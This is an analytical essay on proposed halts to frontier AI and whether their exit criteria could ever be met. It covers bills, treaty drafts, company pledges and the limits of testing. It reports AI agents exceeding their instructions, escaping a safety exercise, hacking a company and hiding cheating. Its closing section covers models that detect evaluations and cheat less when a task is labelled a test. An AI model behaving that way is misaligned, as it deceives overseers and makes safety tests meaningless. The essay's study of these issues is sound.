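# When a Temporary AI Pause Becomes a Permanent Ban: Exit Criteria That May Never Be Met

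## What separates a pause from a ban

A halt on frontier AI is an enforced stop to the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed such halts since 2023, and some staff at the AI companies now want one too. Most proposals present the halt as temporary, with work stopping until a certain date or until somebody has shown that it can continue safely. Nobody yet knows how to show this for the systems that worry people most, so a halt that waits for such a demonstration could last far longer than the word "pause" suggests, and might never end. Some supporters would regard that as a bad drafting mistake, others would be content with it, and a few want it.

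### What a halt would stop, and what it would leave alone

A pause usually targets large training runs. A developer makes a new model by running data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the model's abilities depend heavily on how much computation (or "compute") is used. Training is convenient to regulate because a government can set a limit on compute and look for the chips. In March 2023, thousands of scientists and business people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months.

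Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI among people who all thought the technology dangerous. They agreed on little, but according to *Pause For Thought*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they shared a rough picture of a successful pause. Governments would ban new models above some threshold, such as the compute used to train GPT-4. They would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips. They would refuse to export those chips to countries that stayed out, and would apply the ordinary diplomatic pressure that goes with a treaty. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would remain legal, perhaps under a regulator resembling the US Food and Drug Administration.

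A halt of this kind would leave the chatbots and coding tools already on the market running, along with narrow systems such as a program that reads medical scans. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill against superintelligence in September 2026, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

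Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC introduce bill seeking moratorium on AI data centers* describes a plan by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of new AI data centres until the country has national safeguards. That would not by itself prevent a company from training a larger model in the data centres it already owns. The broadest proposals would also forbid research on new training methods, network designs or better chips. Their supporters want to include research because algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, makes any fixed limit on compute slightly less effective each year.

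### The basic terms

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt declared to be temporary. OpenAI gave a small example in September 2026, when it stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Four weeks later it had tightened security, barred internet access and started training again, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No outside authority enforced this pause, which makes it weaker than the halts that legislators propose, but it had a stated condition for ending and it did end.

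A ban is a halt with no provision for ending. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill that would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called this ban permanent. Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, but the bill would also cover a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The same bill also contains a pause, which would stop work on advanced AI short of superintelligence until a new federal agency was running and had settled its rules. An argument about "the Sanders bill" may therefore concern either the ban or the pause.

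An exit criterion is the condition that must be met before a halt ends. In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with many others, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Sen. Bernie Sanders later quoted their wording in his data-centre bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium*. A criterion is unmeetable when no one can satisfy it, whether in principle, in practice or under the procedure for deciding whether it has been met. A halt that depends on such a criterion is a de facto permanent ban, even if it is temporary on paper.

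The default rule determines what happens if nobody acts, and it can differ between two laws that might look equally temporary when they pass. If a legislature forbids large training runs for six months and then deadlocks, the prohibition lapses and training resumes. If it had instead forbidden them "until the regulator certifies that they are safe", the prohibition would remain in force through the deadlock.

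### Three ways for a halt to end

A halt with a fixed end date needs no judgement about safety to end. It expires even if nobody has learned anything, and people who want more time have to win a new vote or agreement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios story, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a rule of this type, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The 2023 letter is usually put in this category too, but it fits badly because its signatories called for a pause of "at least" six months, which sets a minimum length but no end date.

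Few people who think hard about the subject defend short, fixed pauses. According to *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month stop, even though many of the participants had signed the letter. Companies need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. After the pause, everyone would be back where they started, except that chips would have improved and any country that had kept working would have caught up.

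By contrast, a halt that ends on a condition continues by default until somebody decides that the condition has been met. Much depends on what the condition is and who decides. OpenAI set its own criterion and judged its own compliance, and the pause lasted four weeks. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, proposed a monitoring agency for frontier models. A pause could last just until such an agency existed, which an outsider could check. Under a "surgical" pause, also proposed in the debate, the leading developers would stop just before AI becomes dangerous and wait for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasts. If the lead is two years, the pause is a little under two years. This criterion is sure to be met, because rivals eventually catch up, but it would be met even if safety researchers had made no progress. A criterion of scientific consensus bears directly on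 the danger, but that consensus may never arrive.

(Writers on this subject also use "conditional pause" for a halt that *begins* on a condition, for instance when a model passes a test of its ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Such a halt still needs an exit criterion, and knowing what starts it tells us little about what would stop it.)

The last possibility is a halt that ends only by a new decision. A statute with no expiry stays in force until the legislature repeals it, and a treaty until its parties amend it or withdraw. A ban can therefore end, but it includes no test that developers could pass to make the authorities either lift it or explain why they won't.

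A condition can fall into this last category without anyone intending it. Suppose a law forbids superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety, but does not specify who would measure consensus or what share of scientists would have to agree. Nobody could then declare the condition met, and the halt would end when legislators chose to end it, as a ban does. Whether a halt is a pause or a ban therefore depends less on what the law is called than on whether some identifiable person has the power and the evidence to say that the condition holds.

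### Barnett's indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, gave the most careful definition of an indefinite pause. He meant legal restrictions on developing advanced AI that delay its spread by more than ten years compared with having no restrictions, and that have no fixed, predictable expiry date. He defined advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost below $25 per hour of equivalent human thought.

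Barnett was measuring delay against an imagined world without restrictions, so the length of the restrictions matters only indirectly. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive in 2035, laws count as an indefinite pause only if they delay it past 2045. The restrictions need not last forever. A twelve-year moratorium with a fixed end date would not meet the definition, nor would an open-ended law that a later government repealed after three years. This definition means nobody can tell on the day a halt begins whether it is an indefinite pause, and even afterwards the answer depends on a guess about when advanced AI would have arrived without the halt.

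He put the chance that society would impose such restrictions at between 10 and 50 percent. This was an informal estimate from 2023, not derived from a model. He attached no deadline, so later events can make it more or less plausible but can hardly refute it. His main evidence was a shift in opinion. Before 2022, almost no one who worried about AI risk was demanding immediate strict regulation, but a year later such demands were common. He opposed a long pause, which he thought would probably do more harm than good, and he wanted readers to take the prospect seriously before they campaigned for any pause.

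The estimate is out of date in at least one respect. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that is right, advanced AI would arrive soon without restrictions, and a ten-year delay would mean holding back something companies are about to build. That is harder to sustain than delaying a distant project, though more people may also want the delay because the technology is so close.

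Barnett saw three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments might openly write one into law, out of the kind of fear behind the prohibitions on human cloning. They might begin with a temporary pause and extend it, as Germany did when a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Or they might regulate so strictly that development stops without an announced halt, much as almost nobody in the United States built new nuclear plants for decades, although they stayed legal. Only the open prohibition would be called a ban. Extension and regulation would both produce a permanent ban in practice without anyone having to vote for one.

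### Hardening and collapse

If the exit criterion can't be met, the pause may either become a ban or collapse. It becomes a ban as renewals become routine and officials and companies adjust. It collapses if a government repeals it, a country or company breaks or leaves it (openly or in secret), or cheaper computing makes the limit impossible to police. A collapse ends the pause without solving the problem that prompted it.

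A halt that hardens into a ban deprives people of whatever good advanced AI would have done but keeps them protected, whereas a halt that collapses may leave them with neither the benefits nor the protection. During a halt, chips and ideas about how to use them keep improving. This builds up an overhang, which is capability that developers could reach quickly once they were free to try. Progress that would have come in steps, with time to find faults in each system before the next, might then come in one jump. The developers who move first may also be the least careful, since careful ones are more likely to have obeyed the halt.

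According to *Pause For Thought*, Barnett thought a long halt would either collapse and release the overhang or require governments to apply increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it. Most participants in the debate expected any pause to end eventually, and *Pause For Thought* agreed. It argued that once people can train a powerful system on a laptop, there is no easy way to stop them, and most governments will be unwilling to use the hard ways. It estimated in 2023 that even drastic limits on computing would delay transformative AI only from about 2040 to 2070. Manheim accepted that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade, but doubted that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it no longer served a purpose.

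There is some evidence that a pause could harden into a lasting ban. The same author remarks that Californians of a century ago would have been astonished to learn that their state could more or less ban new housing without a police state. Long prohibitions can grow out of ordinary permits and objections, with no one in charge of the result. Still, the comparison overstates the case for hardening. California's housing rules survive when Texas builds houses, whereas a halt on frontier AI fails in its main purpose if one capable country carries on. A halt could also stand for twenty years, look permanent to everyone living under it, and then fail within months, after twenty years of overhang had built up.

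### Why the question is live in December 2026

OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that developers must slow down. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Condon reported President Trump as saying that the United States will not be "putting on brakes". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Ya Libnan counted no new laws. Legislators and company heads are arguing over how to slow or stop frontier AI before any government has decided how a halt would end.

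## What current proposals say about ending a halt

Proposals for an AI halt describe what it would stop in far more detail than how it would end. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, has one paragraph on the conditions for lifting its restrictions, and a British bill of 42 sections has nothing. When a proposal does include exit terms, a few words often determine whether anyone could ever declare the halt over.

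### The campaigners' terms

The Future of Life Institute has changed its terms for a pause twice since its open letter of March 2023. The letter called for a pause of at least six months that was "public and verifiable" and included all the key developers. If laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments were to "institute a moratorium", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The letter gave no separate length for the moratorium, so it was unclear whether the six months applied to governments too.

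The superintelligence statement of October 2025 sets two conditions for ending its proposed prohibition, scientific consensus and public support, instead of a number of months. Either condition can block an exit, since scientists might be satisfied while voters were not. The statement also says only that the prohibition should be "not lifted before" both are met, so a government could accept that they had been met and still keep the prohibition without departing from the statement.

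In September 2026 the institute's president called instead for licences that would make companies guarantee their systems were safe, and for a halt to "the most dangerous capabilities", above all AI that improves itself (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). He did not say what would end the halt. I would not read much into the omission, since this was a press statement with four demands rather than a draft law.

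Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought the 2023 letter asked for too little and called for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide". The phrase contains neither a date nor a test. His colleagues have since supplied something closer to a test. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead, and which would last until AI development was "no longer catastrophically dangerous". They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

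- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with years of success behind it
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds with care

World leaders might also want to require progress on unemployment, concentrated power and international instability. All of this is advice to negotiators, who would settle the details. The draft's main obligation, in Article I, is a flat promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means".

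Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. They want few parties involved in changing the terms, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. That would make an exit easier to arrange than if a hundred states had to consent, but if both governments had to agree, either could prolong the halt by refusing. The treaty might also break down if leaders feared a secret project elsewhere and judged it more dangerous than abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

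The campaign group PauseAI wants a pause of "indeterminate length", and its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* gives two different tests for ending it. One is broad technical and democratic consensus that "we know how to develop frontier AIs safely". The other is that "building provably safe AI becomes possible". The second test is much more demanding. Engineers broadly agree on how to build safe airliners, for example, but nobody has proved that an airliner will not crash. A regulator would need to know which test applied.

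PauseAI's campaigners give a good reason for stating clearly in advance when development should resume. They want to address the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that growing fear might one day make all AI development taboo or illegal, so that people never get its benefits.

ControlAI, another campaign group, has published a three-phase plan called *A Narrow Path*. If governments carry them out correctly, the measures in the first phase should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. That figure is an estimate of how long the measures would hold, so it is misleading to call them a 20-year ban, as people sometimes do. The plan then proposes international institutions to keep the measures from collapsing.

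### The British bill

ControlAI also wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament in September 2026. The bill is unlikely to pass. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government had already declined to support this one, though it was looking at narrower measures. The bill is still the fullest legal text of its kind, and it proposes a halt without an exit.

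The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. On its face, this includes a system that always obeys its owners, because the definition depends on capability. A developer who had solved the problem of control would therefore still be committing an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. The same penalties apply to automating AI research.

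ControlAI's bill sets time limits or regular reviews for some measures, but not for its prohibition. An emergency direction to a company would last six months at most, and the minister would have to give Parliament reasons for each renewal. The minister would also have to review the case for the required safety precautions at least every six months. The bill would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban as well. It lists five things the treaty should contain, including inspections and a way for new countries to join, but does not list a procedure for ending the treaty.

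### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders's data-centre bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, March 2026), would keep the moratorium in place until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". This exit criterion adds very little, because Congress can repeal any moratorium by passing a law.

In the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause and the permanent ban have separate terms. The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to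 submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, Roll Call reported.

This pause would end once a department was fully staffed and had published rules, which is well within a government's power. Nobody would have to demonstrate anything about AI. The criterion could still fail for political reasons. "Fully staffed" is a strict standard for any government department, and a president who liked the pause could leave posts empty, while one who disliked it could fill them quickly and approve minimal rules. Donald Trump would presumably do the latter, since he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

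The ban has no provision for ending it, so what developers could do after the pause depends on how the law defines superintelligence, and the published definitions differ. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to Stan, the text unveiled on 23 September covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.

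I think the 3 September wording plausibly covers models already on sale. A system would only have to match people across "a broad range" of tasks, which could mean twenty kinds of task or two thousand. The summary also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert. Current chatbots translate, write code, summarise contracts and sit exams at least as well as the average adult, and on an ordinary reading that is a broad range of tasks.

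Casar's assurance that the bill would leave some AI alone supports a narrower reading, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to outlaw familiar products under the name of superintelligence. But the sponsors' summary sets the legal limit at equality with humans, and a prosecutor would start from the statute's definition.

The later wording sets a higher threshold, but whether the best models of late 2026 have already crossed it still depends on which human they are compared with. They may well have if the comparison is with an average adult on work done at a computer, but probably haven't yet if it is with the leading specialist in each field. That leaves some room for new models, though each release reduces it.

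The bill may also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a prohibition Casar drew attention to. These characteristics include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification. Stan, describing the section-by-section summary, calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for, which would have far milder consequences than a ban. If Casar's version is right, some existing systems would already be illegal under the bill. The OpenAI agents that escaped a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios, and that would seem to count as deceiving humans.

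When the pause ended, companies would therefore regain only the right to apply for permission to build systems below a permanent ceiling. Under the first definition, that ceiling may lie at or below the models of 2026, in which case the charters would mostly cover narrow systems and the upkeep of weaker ones. The second definition would allow some improvement, but companies would probably stay well below the ceiling because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for firms. More training also tends to improve a general model at many things at once, so a developer could not easily make one more useful and be sure it stayed below the ceiling. A model that testers found to be above the ceiling would be subject to destruction under the new department's supervision.

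Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. If a later Congress takes it up, the definition will matter more than the terms of the pause.

### What the companies offer

The heads of the AI companies have proposed slowing AI development, which largely removes the need for an exit. In his first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay, in September 2026, Amodei predicted that "progress will still seem fast" even with a slowdown (reported in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He hoped the leading laboratories could agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

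Amodei also ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that develops better versions of itself would be harder still. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." A speed limit can stay in force forever without halting development, so when to lift it is a less pressing question. But developers would still reach dangerous capabilities eventually, whether or not anyone had learned to control them.

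The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November come closer to a halt. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Each limit is in effect a possible pause with its own exit criterion. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, so by their own account one of these pauses could be permanent.

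Such a scheme needs a way to tell when a model has reached a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If Kaplan is right, a model could become far more capable without reaching the agreed limit, and its developer would never have to show the safeguards.

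AI companies have made conditional promises to halt, but the conditions are mostly for starting a halt rather than ending one. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic promising to stop or delay if their models outpaced their safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the same office, reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too.

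The table sets the main terms next to one another. "Unstated" means that the proposal names nobody to decide.

| Proposal | What it would halt | Exit criterion | Who judges | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Unstated | Unclear after six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Unstated | Halt continues |
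| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Large training runs | None | Unstated | Halt continues |
| MIRI draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Development no longer catastrophically dangerous | Executive Council, initially the US and China | Halt continues |
| PauseAI | The largest general models | Broad consensus, or provable safety | Unstated | Halt continues |
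| *A Narrow Path* | Development of superintelligence | Later phases, after about 20 years of prevention | Governments and new institutions | No expiry at 20 years |
| British bill | Superintelligence and automated AI research | None | Parliament, by repeal | Halt continues |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Department fully staffed, with clear rules | In effect, the department | Halt continues |
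| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | None | Congress, by repeal | Halt continues |
| Amodei | Nothing; limits the rate of progress | None needed | Laboratories and governments | Slower progress continues |
| Altman and Brockman | Progress past each agreed limit | Adequate safeguards | Not settled | Limit holds |

In almost every proposal for a real halt, inaction prolongs it. The drafters have mostly left open who could end it.

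### Who wants the halt to end

Some proponents of a halt want it to end and offer a test that somebody could pass. The AI Futures Project, a research group, is the clearest example. It wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and believes people can postpone superintelligence but not prevent it. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the work, describes roughly a decade of slower and more open development, which would allow time to solve alignment and spread the benefits. The signatories of the 2023 letter also belong in this category, at least by the letter's wording, as do Amodei, Altman and Brockman. Sanders and Casar belong in it for their pause, but not for their ban.

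MIRI's researchers also want the halt to end, but they expect it to last a long time. Scher and colleagues write of postponing superintelligence for "potentially decades" and ensuring that it benefits humanity "when eventually developed". They concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but prefer an agreement that allows for a long halt and lets leaders shorten it later. Yudkowsky's position is similar. In their book, he and Nate Soares predict extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, which leaves open that very different techniques might be acceptable.

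I would group PauseAI with MIRI, though less confidently. Its campaigners want the benefits of AI, and they don't estimate how long the pause would last. But if researchers cannot make enough progress on safety, PauseAI's fallback is to try to augment human intelligence with other technologies, which sounds like it could take generations.

ControlAI is harder to classify because its British bill has no exit provision, while *A Narrow Path* has later phases. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti presented *A Narrow Path* as a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement". Its staff may expect to negotiate the exit at the international stage. If so, it is odd that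 the bill's list of what the treaty should contain doesn't include one.

Fewer people want a halt that never ends than the word "permanent" suggests. Sanders and Casar call their ban permanent, but they justify it with concerns about control. Sanders wants to stop "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants to ban systems "too powerful to control". Sobel told Parliament that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". All of these reasons would weaken if somebody learned how to control such systems. According to Fortune, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the American bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future" rather than permanently.

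Aguirre may come closest to wanting a permanent halt. The subtitle of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) is about why and how to "close the gates" to superintelligence and AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning), and what to build instead. He thinks controllable tools can cure diseases and advance science, so he has less reason to want the halt to end. Yet his institute also published the 2025 statement, which sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

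### What would count as evidence of intent

An author's support for the work that could satisfy an exit criterion is better evidence of wanting the halt to end than the wording of the criterion, since anyone can write "until it is safe" and hope that the day never comes. PauseAI does fairly well on this test, because it wants regulators to be able to approve certain training runs so that researchers can learn from larger systems. Under MIRI's draft, the alignment field would have to build its record of success mainly on existing models and small new ones. This would be slower, but it is consistent with the belief that larger models are too dangerous to train.

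The two bills do worse on safety research. Sanders and Casar's summary says the new agency would monitor AI systems, remove dangerous capabilities and destroy superintelligence, but doesn't include research into making superintelligence safe among its tasks. Under the British bill, a person who intentionally advances superintelligence cannot plead that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes", so the offence could apply to a safety researcher who needed to build a more capable model to study it. The British bill also provides no research money, but this is weaker evidence, because an MP cannot commit public funds through a private member's bill without the government's agreement.

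Someone who opposes safety research and also demands proof of safety is asking for a ban. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* criticizes the research but doesn't demand proof. It calls for stopping AI development "until we have a necessary safety conversation", which could take a week or go on indefinitely.

It would also help to know whether an author will say in advance what result would be enough to end a halt, and then keep to that test. MIRI's proposal is vulnerable on this point. Scher and colleagues observe that people may support a halt without worrying about misaligned AI, because it would also help with unemployment, war and misuse. Seeking these people's support is sensible, but each new group may bring its own condition for ending the halt. Even if alignment research succeeded, some supporters could still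 oppose ending the halt because they had backed it for other reasons.

The companies, by contrast, are suspected of wanting to declare a criterion met too early, since they would gain from it. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic, Berkowitz reported. The best evidence against such a charge is a company's willingness to let someone else judge. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could monitor safety practices and report incidents, and Altman has said that OpenAI will do the same. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, went further and asked for a law that could block the most advanced models if they prove unsafe, which would take the decision away from the company.

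## Why some exit criteria cannot be met

An honest and independent judge with full power to end a halt may still be unable to end it, because of what the exit criterion requires. A criterion can be out of reach for five reasons:

- It may be impossible in principle. A law might wait for a method that can certify any AI program as safe, and a theorem from the 1930s implies that no such method exists.
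- It may be beyond any feasible test, such as evidence that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in several hundred billion tasks.
- It may be circular, because only the halted systems could supply the evidence. Nobody can show that a control method works on superintelligence while building one is a crime.
- It may be too vague for anyone to declare it satisfied, like "broad scientific consensus" in a law that names nobody to measure it.
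- It may depend on agreement that will not come, for instance between governments that each expect the other to gain more from a restart.

Better drafting can cure vagueness and sometimes circularity. It can do nothing about a theorem and very little about the cost of testing.

### Proof that any program is safe

Alan Turing showed that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can tell, for every computer program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses this result to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine.

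Their proof assumes a checker that can always determine correctly whether running a given program would harm people. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can affect nobody, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so checking whether it is harmful would also reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

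To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They add that, by a related result called Rice's theorem, no general method could even recognise a superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments is a paradox in which a machine that must obey every order is ordered to disobey, and so fails whatever it does.

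Both arguments defeat very strong standards. Yampolskiy's paradox rules out obedience to every conceivable order, which no sensible regulator would need. The undecidability proof rules out a checker that is right about *every* program, whereas a regulator would have one particular system to assess. Plenty of individual programs are easy to verify. A regulator could also use a cautious checker that is allowed to answer "don't know", and refuse permission whenever it does. Some safe systems would fail, but no dangerous one would pass. (Strictly, the theorem also concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, though far too many to search.)

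Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this reply. They note that engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling, and that billions of people use phones without any formal guarantee that an app won't start a nuclear war. But they think a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not work within such restrictions. Their theorem doesn't settle this central point, which is a judgement about what a useful machine has to be like.

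*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) takes the opposite view of what is feasible. It proposes that engineers design a system to be verifiable, which is much easier than verifying whatever a training run produces. They would need a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Developers would have to provide such guarantees above some level of risk or capability. The paper calls it plausible that the approach could succeed while remaining competitive with systems that have no guarantees.

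Guaranteed safety depends on the world model being right. For a program that controls a reactor's cooling pumps, engineers can write down the relevant physics and check it against measurements. A general assistant that designs drugs and negotiates contracts would need a model of human bodies and institutions, and a superintelligence might find the places where that model is wrong. Guaranteed safety therefore looks attainable for narrow systems, but nobody has shown how to attain it for a system that acts across the whole world.

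The undecidability argument does not rule out PauseAI's stricter test, provable safety, because that test concerns what engineers can build. It might still take a very long time to meet.

### Failure rates too low to test

Without a proof, a regulator has to rely largely on tests. Suppose testers run a system n times, the runs are independent, and it never fails. If the true chance of failure in each run is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they need three million clean runs.

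If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The developer would presumably retrain the model to remove the fault. Since the retrained model is in effect a new system, its test record would have to start again.

Three million runs are manageable for software if each test is short. A thousand copies of a model could finish them in about two days if each test took a minute, but would need nearly three years if each were an eight-hour task.

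But one in a million is a lax standard for a system in wide use. If a model carried out 100 million tasks a day (an invented figure) and one in a million ended in catastrophe, there would be a hundred catastrophes a day. Keeping the expected number to one per decade would require a rate of about one in 365 billion, and testers would need about 1.1 trillion clean runs to demonstrate it.

Designers of airliners and nuclear reactors face the same problem, but they can test components separately and combine the results using well-understood physics. Nobody yet has a theory of neural networks good enough to do this, so AI developers have to rely much more on the tests themselves.

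### Tests that a model can recognise

The rule of three assumes that each test is an independent sample of the conditions the system will meet in real use. AI tests fall far short of this assumption. Testers write the scenarios, so they cover the dangers they have thought of. All copies of a model share the same weights, and a million tests will miss a harmful response if they all omit the rare circumstance that triggers it. Training can also make a test unreliable. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report.

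A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not change its behavior as a result. In the worst case, though, it would behave well in every run where it suspected a test, and only the other 4 percent would be informative. Only 120,000 of the three million clean runs would then count, and the bound would weaken from one in a million to one in 40,000. Even that would be optimistic, because the 4 percent would not be a random sample of real use.

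The evidence on how much behaviour actually changes is mixed:

- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports from Anthropic's own figures that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.
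- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task on which models tend to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57 to 53 percent.
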